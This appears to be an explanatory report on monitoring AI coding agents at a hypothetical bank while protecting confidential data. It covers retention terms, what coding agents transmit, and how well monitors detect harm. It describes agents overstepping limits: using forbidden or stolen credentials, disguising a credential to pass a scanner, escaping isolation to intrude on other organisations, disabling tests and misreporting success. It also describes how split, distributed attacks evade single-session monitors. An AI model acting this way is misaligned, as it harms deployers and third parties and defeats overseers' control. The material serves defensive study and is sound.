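# Monitoring AI agents without exposing confidential data

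## What a monitor reads and why it is sensitive

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it can do harm, but an agent edits files, runs programs and logs in to other systems itself, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Some deployers, the organisations that use agents on their own data, therefore run monitors. A monitor is a program, usually an AI model too, that reads an agent's activity and flags or blocks what looks harmful.

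A monitor reads the transcript, which is the full record of an agent's session, with its instructions, files opened, commands run, results and replies. Monitors generally do better when they can see more of the transcript. But a bank's transcript contains a lot of information the bank has promised to keep confidential, and the most capable monitors tend to run on another company's servers.

### One session at a bank

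In this invented example, engineers at a bank use a coding agent. A program that calculates overdraft fees crashed overnight, and an engineer asks the agent to fix it. The transcript might look like this.

| Line | What the transcript records | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer tells the agent to find the fault and fix it, and not to touch the live customer database | The engineer's name, a fault in the bank's systems, the limits of the agent's authority |
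| 2 | The agent opens the fee program | The bank's source code, including how it prices overdrafts |
| 3 | The agent opens a settings file to see which database the program uses | The database's address and its password, in plain text |
| 4 | The agent runs the program on a copy of last night's data, and the error message prints the record that caused the crash | The name of a client, Harrow Shipping (also invented), and its overdrawn balance |
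| 5 | The agent rewrites a few lines and runs the tests, which pass | A weakness in the old code |
| 6 | The agent submits the change for a colleague's approval and reports the job as fixed | Not much that is new |

Real sessions run longer. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions from public GitHub projects, and those with a log averaged about 46 tool calls each. Viewing, searching and editing files made up 40% of the calls, and shell commands another 37%. A colleague normally reviews the finished code change, which does not show which files the agent read or which commands it ran.

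Line 3 may contain a live password, although development machines should only hold dummy ones. A post on the blog eve.gd (2026) explains that smaller services may offer no test mode and take a lot of time to imitate locally, so live keys can end up in developers' settings files. According to course slides from UT Austin, every tool call the agent is permitted to make can reach a readable secret in its workspace, and so can malicious instructions that steer such a call.

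Line 4 is a common kind of accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they identified in third-party add-ons for agents. The add-on prints diagnostic details, and the agent software includes any printed output in the model's input. Even transcripts of open-source work need cleaning. Before releasing almost 18,000 coding sessions from public projects in *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) ran one tool to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers and another to remove keys and passwords.

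In a variant of the bank's session, the agent takes the password from line 3 after the tests pass, logs in to the live database and corrects Harrow Shipping's record by hand. The code change and closing message are the same as before, and only the transcript shows the login. A reader can tell that the login was wrong because the engineer forbade it in line 1. The reader can judge how bad it was from the password and the client record, so the evidence against the agent is mostly the bank's confidential data.

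Agents do sometimes behave like this. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call it overeagerness, meaning surprising, sometimes reckless action that goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect, in pursuit of the user's own goal. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and continued it with a second model writing the user's messages and the tools' results. In one scenario, the system rejected the agent's credential while a colleague's valid one lay in a nearby file. Across the three models tested, the agent took the colleague's credential in between 1% and 6% of continuations. The scenario invited this behavior, so these are not rates for ordinary work.

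### Processing, retaining, reading and training

A deployer that asks its provider (the company that runs the AI model) what happens to its data is asking several questions, and a reassuring answer to one doesn't answer the others.

The provider has to process the text to answer, even under zero data retention, which is a provider's commitment not to keep a customer's prompts and responses once it has processed a request. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets out the terms for the company's most capable models, automated safety classifiers also examine all traffic in real time, even when a customer has a zero-retention arrangement.

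Retention means keeping the text afterwards, and Anthropic's default for those same models is at least 30 days. Human review, in which a person reads the text, is a separate step, so retained text may go unread. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

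Finally, training means using the text to build a later model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also makes separate promises about retention, staff access and training, with an exception for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. The choice about training sometimes affects retention. On consumer accounts, Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days otherwise.

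A "no training" clause in the bank's contract doesn't specify how long the provider can store Harrow Shipping's balance. The same questions apply to the bank's own monitor. It might keep only a verdict from each transcript, but if its alerts quote the offending line, the alert queue will contain the password, and anyone who opens the alert will see it.

### Before the act or after it

Some monitors check an action before it takes effect. In the bank's session, such a monitor would compare the login command with line 1 and block it. Others read the transcript later and can only report what happened.

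For a single irreversible act, blocking is clearly better, but the monitor has to decide quickly, based only on what has happened so far. Baumann and colleagues found that half of all turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ended within about 20 seconds. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent hands back control. Engineers would not long tolerate a check that added several seconds to every command.

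A harmful plan can also consist of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal agent that tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked one of its commands for containing a credential, so the agent disguised the credential and carried on. OpenAI suspended use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session live and can pause it and alert the user. When staff replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This sort of monitor falls between the other two, since it may let the first few steps through but can still prevent the last one.

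The choice affects confidentiality because it determines how much text must be kept. A monitor that decides on the spot can discard the text when the session ends. Reading afterwards requires keeping the transcript, and comparing sessions requires keeping many. Comparison helps when each prompt looks merely odd on its own, as in Anthropic's example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through.

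### Four threats and who should hear of them

Who ought to receive an alert depends on what has gone wrong, and for some threats the obvious recipient is the wrong one.

| Threat | Who suffers | Who holds the evidence | Who can be trusted with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer misuses the model, for example to prepare a cyberattack | Outsiders, such as the attack's targets | The customer, who has reason to hide it; the provider, for as long as it keeps the requests | The provider. An alert that goes only to the customer warns the culprit |
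| An insider or a thief uses a customer's account | The customer, its clients, and anyone the intruder attacks through the account | The customer, in login records and transcripts; the provider may notice unusual traffic | The customer's security team, but not the account's holder until the team has ruled that person out |
| Text that the agent reads misleads it | The deployer and its clients; outsiders if the agent sends or publishes something | The deployer, whose transcript shows both the text and what the agent did next | The deployer's security team and the engineer who started the session |
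| The agent exceeds its instructions unprompted | The deployer and its clients, sometimes unrelated companies | The deployer, or the provider where it runs the agent itself | The engineer and the security team; also the provider, whose model works for other customers, though it can do without the client data |

Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in September 2026, flags from stored activity go to the customer, whose staff handle them. Under the one OpenAI previewed in August, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. Both suit an honest bank with one dishonest employee. They work less well when the customer itself intends harm, because the provider then has to act on whatever signals reach it directly.

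Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved enterprise customers' stolen credentials, and that this is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. Kramer (2026), in *Blacklight*, catalogues the files that four widely used coding agents leave on an engineer's computer, and warns that a valid access token among them may let a thief impersonate the user's agent session.

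Security researchers call the third threat prompt injection when an attacker has planted the text, but text that no attacker planted can pose the same threat. OpenAI told an agent to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The instructions in a public code repository were to submit results publicly, so the agent found a way out of its restricted environment and did so.

The most serious known example of an agent exceeding its instructions occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions that no human directed. It also reports that one agent hesitated over running unauthorised code and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which shows how the last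 two threats can occur together.

In this incident, a warning also reached the wrong people. An internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand why this mattered. OpenAI's timeline dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11 and 12 July, and the alert that exposed the agents' activity came on 19 July.

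### The bank's assumed figures

Suppose the bank has 400 engineers who together run 10,000 agent sessions a week, and 5 of those sessions contain a serious unwanted act, such as the login to the live database. That is 25 sessions per engineer per week, and one in every 2,000 sessions contains a serious unwanted act.

At the average Richards and colleagues measured, 10,000 sessions would contain about 456,000 tool calls. Microsoft's traces of GitHub Copilot point to a similar scale. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues counted 761 million model calls in 13 million sessions, or nearly 60 per session. Spending just five minutes on each of the bank's transcripts would take 833 hours a week, the full-time work of about 21 people. This is why monitoring is automated, and why it matters how many of the five sessions a monitor catches and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake.

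Five may be too few. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of evading oversight and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. At the bank, 2% would be 200 sessions a week. Much of the gap between five and 200 comes from what counts as an incident. Transluce's cases include agents that falsely claimed a reviewer's approval or quietly disabled tests, and most banks would treat many of those as bad work rather than as security incidents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back. Broken constraints were the most common kind, at 38%, and actions beyond the stated scope made up 10%. In about nine in ten episodes, the harm was extra effort and lost trust for the developer, with no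 irreversible damage to a system.

That study could only count failures that a developer noticed and complained about, so it would miss an unnoticed login to a database. Its sessions, like Transluce's, also come largely or wholly from developers who work in public, unlike bank staff. The most relevant evidence is in the providers' internal traffic, which outsiders cannot use, as Lim and Neo point out. A real bank should treat the five as a placeholder until it has its own count.

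### Unread transcripts and widely read ones

Recording an agent's transcripts protects no one unless someone reads them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The review began on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day, though the evidence had been available for up to three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

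A transcript that many people can read is itself a leak. Kramer says stored sessions can reveal code, commands with credentials in them, internal addresses, deployment procedures and business context, and ranks the sessions as the most useful thing for an intruder to download after login material. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) adds that a credential that enters a model's context gets copied into systems built to store and retrieve data rather than keep it secret, which makes the damage hard to bound afterwards. Kramer's evidence concerns files on individual computers, and there seems to be no public account so far of anyone stealing a monitor's whole store of transcripts. But a store that takes in 10,000 sessions a week would be more valuable to a thief than one engineer's laptop.

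Confidential data is also exposed when a well-meaning person reads it. Many of the regulated companies that Anthropic consulted work under rules about who may see legally privileged material or non-public information, and they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. If an outside analyst opens the bank's alert and sees Harrow Shipping's overdraft, the analyst has learned something the client never agreed to share.

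AI providers face pressure both to retain customers' data for safety monitoring and not to retain it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic conceded that mandatory retention would be unpopular and might lose it business, but defended it as essential for catching attacks that span many requests. That same month, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced that customers would be able to hold the retained data themselves. Eight members of a resilience centre for the largest US banks had helped work out the terms. The centre's chief executive, Scott DePasquale, is quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* as saying that they had to settle who would keep the data and the encryption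 keys, how much the automated checks could see, and when, if ever, a person could read the content.

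## Tracing where code and transcripts already go

Before the bank adds a monitor, it should list every party that already receives data from its agents. If an agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the provider gets each file the agent opens, including the settings file with the database password. A monitor run by the same provider may therefore not expose the password to anyone new. The bank can then check whether each proposed monitor adds a recipient to the list, stores data for longer or lets another person read it.

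The amount of stored data can grow a lot without anyone new receiving it. Anthropic's Compliance API lets a business customer retrieve transcripts of its staff's sessions. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, these transcripts are stored on Anthropic's servers and include prompts, responses and tool activity. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, transcripts from engineers' own machines are stored for six years unless the customer has set its own limit. At the bank's assumed 10,000 sessions a week, Anthropic would hold about 43,000 transcripts at any one time with 30 days of storage, and about 3.1 million with six years.

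Other monitoring products add a recipient. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, offers a plugin that streams every session and tool call from five coding agents into its own product. If Arize hosts that product, the bank has to add Arize to its list of companies that receive its data.

### What coding agents send

In the broadest network measurement, made between July and September 2025, Pye put seven coding agents behind a proxy that decrypted their traffic (*What data do coding agents send, and where to?*). Each agent ran alone in a restricted network environment and followed the same script: explore a small game, add a leaderboard with a local database, push the change, upload a test report to a public file-sharing site, and read a file of cloud credentials outside the project. If an agent had telemetry settings, Pye ran it with telemetry off, then on, then on with the telemetry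 addresses blocked. The software has changed since, and Pye's employer sells a network firewall, so the patterns are more useful now than the exact figures.

**Model requests** carry most of the sensitive text. The agents commonly resent the whole conversation with every prompt or tool call, and most of Claude Code's requests reached 200 to 300 KB. If the bank's agent works this way and opens the settings file on the third of 46 tool calls, the password leaves the bank more than 40 times in one session. Files outside the project are also at risk. Five of the seven agents read the cloud credentials, two of them without asking first.

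Companies other than the one whose model the engineer picks may also receive the data. Junie, the agent from the software company JetBrains, sent all prompts through the company's servers and used an OpenAI model to summarise steps, although Pye had selected Claude. The code editor Zed also relayed requests through its own servers. Its autocomplete sent the open file and recent changes every few characters, including code that nobody had asked an agent to read. Zed's *AI Privacy* promises that model providers keep nothing, except where a provider requires retention for safety, as Anthropic does for its most capable models.

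**Product telemetry** is data about how people use the software. Claude Code sent almost a thousand telemetry requests in one run, totaling 2.4 MB, mostly identifiers and metadata. That fits Anthropic's *Data usage*, which states that these metrics include no code or file paths. Cursor's telemetry did include file paths. GitHub Copilot kept contacting three telemetry addresses after Pye had turned telemetry off, although many of those requests were empty. No agent stopped working when Pye blocked the telemetry addresses that could be separated from the rest. For a bank with 400 engineers, blocking these addresses on the network is more dependable than relying on a settings file for each engineer.

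**Crash reports** often go to a different company. Claude Code sends errors to Sentry, an error-tracking service, and in Pye's test in the UK an error report went to a US address. Claude Code's `/feedback` command exposes far more, because it sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. An engineer who reports a bug this way can undo the 30-day limit the bank's lawyers negotiated, at least for that session.

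**Repository uploads** send code that the agent may never open. Some uploads are part of how the product works. When an engineer starts Claude Code on the web, Anthropic clones the repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic runs. Cursor uploads code to build a search index. Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, writes that Cursor indexes the code on the user's machine and sends only embeddings, which are numerical representations used for search. Pye's capture contradicts this, at least for the 2025 version, because one upload request contained the readable text of a source file. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, which is closer to the capture, reports that Cursor uploads the code in chunks, computes the embeddings and discards the text.

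**Connected third-party tools** are easy to forget because the agent calls them mid-task. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to outside services. OpenAI warns that an MCP server's operator applies its own retention policy to the data it receives, and Anthropic's zero-retention terms don't cover third-party integrations. Claude Code also sends a site's hostname to Anthropic for a safety check before it fetches a page. It does this by default, even when the model runs on another company's cloud.

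**Local session files** stay on the engineer's computer. Claude Code stores its transcripts there in plain text for 30 days by default, so engineers can resume a session. The bank should find out whether its backup software copies them elsewhere.

### The Grok Build uploads

In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's command-line coding agent, was sending far more data than its tasks required. For *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, cereblab (2026) decrypted the agent's traffic with a proxy and planted a unique marker in each test file, so that any marker in the traffic would identify the file it came from.

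In one test, the repository held 12 GB of random files that the model never read. Requests to the model totaled 192 KB, but a separate storage channel sent 5.10 GiB before cereblab stopped the run. In another test, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files, then captured the upload and rebuilt the repository from it. The copy contained a marker from an unopened file and the full history of changes. A second, unrelated repository gave the same result. Uploading the history is particularly risky because it can still contain passwords that engineers have deleted from the current files.

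Grok also sent a file of fake passwords unredacted after reading it. Any cloud-hosted agent may do that, but Grok also put a second copy in an archive bound for storage. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting didn't stop the repository upload, because the setting only controlled training.

In a first attempt at the measurement, cereblab watched the network traffic of only one process, saw less than 1 MB, and wrongly concluded that the large uploads were failing. A separate process was sending them, so anyone at the bank who repeats the measurement should capture all traffic from the machine.

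The tests showed that xAI received and stored the code, but not that xAI trained on it or that employees read it. Cereblab did not test whether the upload included files that developers had told Git, the version-control software, to ignore. Some other reports are harder to assess. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who ran the tool in a home directory and reported that it uploaded SSH keys, a password database and personal photos. A developer commenting on cereblab's analysis found 339 queued uploads in local logs, including some from a session that covered a whole home directory, but queued uploads may never have left the machine.

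The behaviour doesn't seem to have been standard in the industry. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex sent no copy of the repository in cereblab's comparison runs. Gemini CLI sent none while idle, but a usage quota cut off its more realistic test.

On 13 July the same version of Grok Build stopped uploading repositories, because xAI had changed a setting on its servers. cereblab retested six times and saw no uploads. xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, said on X that it had never retained code from customers with zero-retention agreements. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), Musk promised that everything users had uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". Musk also wrote that keeping some data helps with debugging, but that does little to explain why Grok Build collected a repository's entire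 history.

Two days later the company published the tool's source code. In a statement that Willison quotes, it acknowledged that during the early beta it had retained data by default for users without zero-retention terms, and said this default ended on 12 July. It also claimed to have respected users' choice to disable uploads. That is hard to reconcile with cereblab's result unless the company meant a different control, and developers did find a configuration option that blocked the repository upload. Consumers also got a `/privacy` command, but cereblab found that it only changed what the company kept, and the tool still sent the same data.

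CyberInsider noted that the company had not disclosed how many users the uploads affected, how long it had stored the data or whether it would notify anyone. Axios added that customers had no clear way to verify the deletion. A bank in this position should replace every password in the uploaded files and their history, whatever the company promises.

### What an outside check cannot show

A network capture describes one version of the software under one set of server settings. The Grok result was out of date within days, and a provider could reverse such a change just as quickly. The bank should repeat its captures after updates and on a schedule. Published source code helps engineers see what a tool can send, but not what happens on the provider's servers.

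No capture can prove that a provider deleted a transcript after 30 days, made no other copies or kept its employees from reading it. The bank has to rely on documentation and its contract for those assurances. Documentation written in good faith can still be unclear. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, which require 30-day retention. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says only that the company will delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. The bank should enter the longer period in its inventory and ask for the shorter one in writing. A contract gives the bank a claim if the provider breaks its promise, though it can't prevent the breach.

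Some providers offer partial evidence. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed that shows customers when Anthropic staff manually view their prompts or responses. This is better than a promise, although Anthropic writes the log. Consumers have had less evidence. As of January 2026, users of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI had no web page listing which of their transcripts the provider held, according to Data Leverage's *The Coding Agent Data Deal*.

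### What providers keep by default

The type of account often matters more than the tool. An engineer who signs in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a personal ChatGPT account gets consumer terms, even on a work laptop. In the table below, the Copilot and Cursor rows and the training default for consumer Codex accounts come from Arize's reading of the companies' documents on 15 July 2026. The 30-day figure for consumer Codex accounts comes from Data Leverage. The Grok rows draw on *Security*, a page that SpaceXSI, xAI's successor, updated in October. The remaining entries come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages.

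| Tool and account | Training by default | Storage by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, business | No | Up to 30 days |
| Claude Code, consumer | The user chooses | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training |
| Codex, business through the API | No | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, sometimes also saved responses |
| Codex, consumer | Yes, unless the user opts out | 30 days after opting out |
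| GitHub Copilot, business | No, by contract | Ask GitHub |
| GitHub Copilot, consumer | Yes, since 24 April 2026, unless the user opts out | Ask GitHub |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode on | No | Zero-retention agreements with model providers, but Cursor may store prompts flagged for abuse |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode off | Possible | Possible, including the codebase |
| Grok, business through the API | No | 30 days |
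| Grok Build, consumer | A consent screen asks | A consent screen asks |

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts and responses as well as the output of its automated classifiers. OpenAI creates these logs for all API use by default and may keep them longer than 30 days if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm. The API that Codex used in Pye's capture can also save responses for at least 30 days so that an application can retrieve them later, unless the request turns this off. One provider may therefore store two copies for the bank under different rules.

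Retention periods can be much longer for flagged text. Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as violating its usage policy, and keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. A security engineer at the bank who asks an agent to test a login page for weaknesses could plausibly trigger such a flag, and the client data in that session might then be kept well past 30 days. Zero-retention terms shorten many retention periods, but they also have exceptions for flagged content.

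### The bank's inventory

This example assumes that the bank's engineers run Claude Code on their own computers through Anthropic's API, under a business contract with standard retention, and use a model that has no special retention rules. It also assumes that the agent can read and update tickets in a tracking service run by another company. The finished inventory might look like this.

| Flow | What it carries | Who receives it | How long it lasts | How the bank checks or limits it |
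|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model requests | Instructions, fee program, database password, Harrow Shipping's balance | Anthropic | Up to 30 days, or two years if flagged | Network capture for what leaves; contract for deletion |
| Product telemetry | Identifiers, timings, tool names | Anthropic | Unknown; ask Anthropic | Capture; turn off and block |
| Crash reports | Error details, possibly more | Sentry | Unknown; ask Anthropic | Capture; turn off and block |
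| Feedback | The full conversation, including the password | Anthropic | Five years | Disable the command |
| Repository upload | Nothing expected from local sessions; the whole repository from web sessions | Anthropic | Terms of the account | Marker in an unopened file, then a capture; forbid web sessions |
| Ticket service | Ticket text and whatever the agent writes there | The service's operator | The operator's terms | The operator's contract; a test ticket |
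| Local session files | The whole transcript in plain text | Anyone who can open the engineer's files, perhaps a backup service | 30 days, longer in backups | Inspect the folder and backup settings |
| Personal accounts and unapproved agents | Any code the engineer opens, perhaps the whole repository | Other providers | Consumer terms | Search network logs for providers' addresses; block them |

Some of these rows need fixing whether or not the bank buys a monitor. Disabling feedback takes little effort, and replacing the password in the settings file with a dummy would remove the worst item from several rows. The bank will ask Anthropic in writing about the unknown storage periods.

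The bank can use the inventory to judge proposals for monitors more precisely. The Compliance API would not lengthen storage under the present set-up, because it excludes Claude Code sessions that run through Anthropic's developer platform, as the bank's do. If the bank moved its engineers to accounts that the API covers and set no retention limit, Anthropic would store Harrow Shipping's balance for six years instead of 30 days. If the bank sent transcripts to a second company, the inventory would need a new row for that company, listing the password among the data it receives. A monitor on the bank's own servers would add no outside recipient, but the bank would have to record which employees could open its alerts.

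## Measuring what a monitor misses when it sees less

A monitor on the bank's own servers would probably catch fewer of the five harmful sessions than a stronger model on another company's servers. We can measure this loss by comparing the monitors' recall (the share of harmful sessions they flag) and false-positive rates (the share of harmless sessions they flag).

Suppose one monitor reads everything and another works under some restriction, such as a weaker model or missing files. The rates in this table and the ten minutes a reviewer spends on each alert are assumptions.

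| One week at the bank (assumed) | Monitor that reads everything | Restricted monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful sessions caught, out of 5 | 4.5 on average | 3 on average |
| False alarms, from 9,995 harmless sessions | About 100 | About 300 |
| Reviewer time | About 17 hours | About 50 hours |
| Alerts that are real | About 1 in 23 | About 1 in 101 |

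The restricted monitor would miss 104 harmful sessions a year, compared with 26 for the other monitor, and it requires three times as much reviewing. Almost all of that work comes from false positives, because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 2,000 to one. Reviewers who open a hundred alerts to find one real incident may also start closing alerts without reading them properly.

Most monitors give each session a suspicion score, and the deployer sets the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more but also raises more false alarms, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. It also matters whether that rate is per tool call or per session. If a monitor checked every tool call separately and wrongly flagged 1% of them at random, it would raise a false alarm in about 37% of sessions with 46 calls. At the bank, that would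 be about 3,700 sessions a week.

### A weaker monitoring model

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave agents an ordinary main task and a secret side task, and tested whether monitors noticed the side task. It used six main tasks, such as looking up election results on Wikipedia, and nine side tasks, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. The monitors saw the main task and the transcript but not the secret instruction. METR set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of innocent runs, which at the bank would mean about 500 false alarms a week.

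Monitors caught agents more often when the monitor was more capable, and less often when the agent was. METR measures capability by time horizon, which is roughly how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time it would take a human. When monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio between the agent's time horizon and the monitor's helped predict how often the agent went undetected. If the bank upgrades its coding agent but keeps an old monitor, the monitor's recall will probably fall.

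The weaker monitors sometimes detected a suspicious action but misjudged it. GPT-4o detected an agent downloading and running a tool that searches for ways to attack a computer, but treated this as something that could be part of the assigned task. A weak monitor at the bank might similarly detect the login to the live database but treat it as part of fixing the crash. GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run of the clearer and longer side tasks.

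The task set was small, and few of the agents seriously tried to hide. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Larger monitors were generally better at monitoring the same GPT-5 model, and reasoning monitors improved when they reasoned for longer. Neither source gives a simple rule for how much recall changes with model size.

Anthropic published more precise numbers in its risk report on Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. It tested a monitor built on the model Opus 4.6, with and without reasoning before the verdict. On 69 successful hidden side tasks, reasoning raised the share flagged from 70% to 93%. On a harder set of 20 cases, reasoning didn't help: the monitor flagged 90% without it and 87% with it. Reasoning also raised the share of real internal traffic flagged from 0.3% to 1%, so some of the gain may have come from flagging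 more of everything. At the bank, that increase would raise the number of alerts from 30 to 100 a week.

A strong model can also fail by refusing to answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests ways of detecting sabotage by agents. One of its monitors, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to judge about half of one agent's harmful steps, mostly citing its policy on cybersecurity content. It refused only about 5% of the harmless steps, so a refusal was evidence that a step was harmful. Software that treats "no answer" as "no alert" would miss those harmful steps. Another monitor, Sol 6.1, gave the maximum score so often that for some agents no threshold produced a low false-positive rate.

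Apart from the published figures for Watcher, a monitor that runs on the user's own machine, there seems to be no public comparison of a local and an external monitor on the same confidential business transcripts, so the 30-point gap in the bank's table is a guess.

### One session at a time

Coding agents tend to resend the whole conversation with each request, so a monitor that reads only the latest request can still see the earlier steps of that session. It can't see earlier sessions or those from other accounts. This limit hardly matters for the unauthorised database login, because one transcript contains both the prohibition and the login. It matters much more if an employee has an agent open one client's file per session for three months.

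Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built an attack to exploit this weakness. A coordinating model had the full goal, a difficult hacking exercise. It gave small pieces, worded as ordinary engineering, to agents in separate conversations, as if they belonged to different users. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor almost always caught attacks that split the work within one conversation, but it caught the distributed version only 20% of the time.

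Their linked monitor gives each request a suspicion score, then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When enough suspicion builds up in a group, a language model reads the most suspicious items together. In the main experiment, a campaign counted as caught once the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the linked monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the best standard monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. At 85% recall, the linked monitor disrupted 4.3% of harmless conversations and the standard one disrupted 9%.

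The advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and the bank's assumed ratio of 2,000 to one is well above the ratios in this experiment. The method also depends on the fragments resembling each other. During two months of attacks on the system, testers found that renaming files could scatter one campaign across several groups and delay its detection. The researchers changed the design in response.

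Real attackers do divide their work. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies. In parallel, the group searched security products for unknown flaws, surveyed foreign government networks, wrote malware and carried out intrusions. Lead agents divided some of the work among many subagents, and saved records kept target lists and stolen credentials available from one session to the next.

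A monitor that read only one of these sessions might take the user for a researcher studying a security product or an administrator listing servers. Together, the sessions show someone finding flaws in a product and then attacking organisations that use it. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not explain how it connected the sessions, so the case shows why linking sessions is useful but not how much it adds.

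Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier, more explicit case involving a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025. According to Brown and colleagues, the attackers split their operation against about thirty victims into innocent-looking tasks, and Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

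### Hidden reasoning and hidden files

Many models write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they act. In METR's experiment, monitors caught on average 80% of the side tasks that GPT-5 completed when they could read its reasoning, and 52% when they could not. At the bank, those rates would mean catching 4 harmful sessions a week with the reasoning and 2.6 without it. (The post's opening summary puts the gain at over 50 percentage points, but that seems to be the relative increase.) The difference was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because monitors caught it very often anyway.

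OpenAI ran 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs.

These results may overstate the loss for the bank. GPT-5 monitors tended to fail when the agent could do most of the side task by thinking and only had to write down a short answer. But logging in to a live database leaves a command in the transcript, whatever the agent was thinking. The reasoning would still help a reviewer tell whether the agent misread the engineer's instruction or ignored it.

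Deployers usually want to withhold file contents more than reasoning, but there is much less evidence on how withholding file contents affects monitoring. No published experiment seems to remove file contents from agents' transcripts, leave everything else in place and measure the change in the monitor's recall.

The nearest evidence comes from the same risk report. Besides a monitor that reads prompts and responses, Anthropic runs one that reads only what the agent writes, not the prompts containing the files and command results the agent works from. In a set of test conversations with hidden side tasks, selected for stealthiness, this monitor flagged 96% from the reasoning alone. On single artificial responses it flagged 72%. The two monitors faced different test cases, so the figures don't isolate the effect of removing files. They do suggest that a deployer could withhold files and still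 catch a lot if the monitor gets the agent's full reasoning. But an agent that reasons about the overdraft crash may well mention Harrow Shipping by name, so withholding files would not remove all the confidential data.

More text can make a monitor worse. On Anthropic's hard test set, the monitor that reasoned before its verdict flagged 87% of the harmful transcripts. It flagged 63% when Anthropic added 200,000 tokens of harmless activity before each transcript (a token is a word or part of one), and 32% when Anthropic added another 200,000 after it. Anthropic considers the last test less like its own practice, because it runs the monitor many times during a transcript. The bank should also run its monitor repeatedly during long sessions instead of submitting each session whole at the end.

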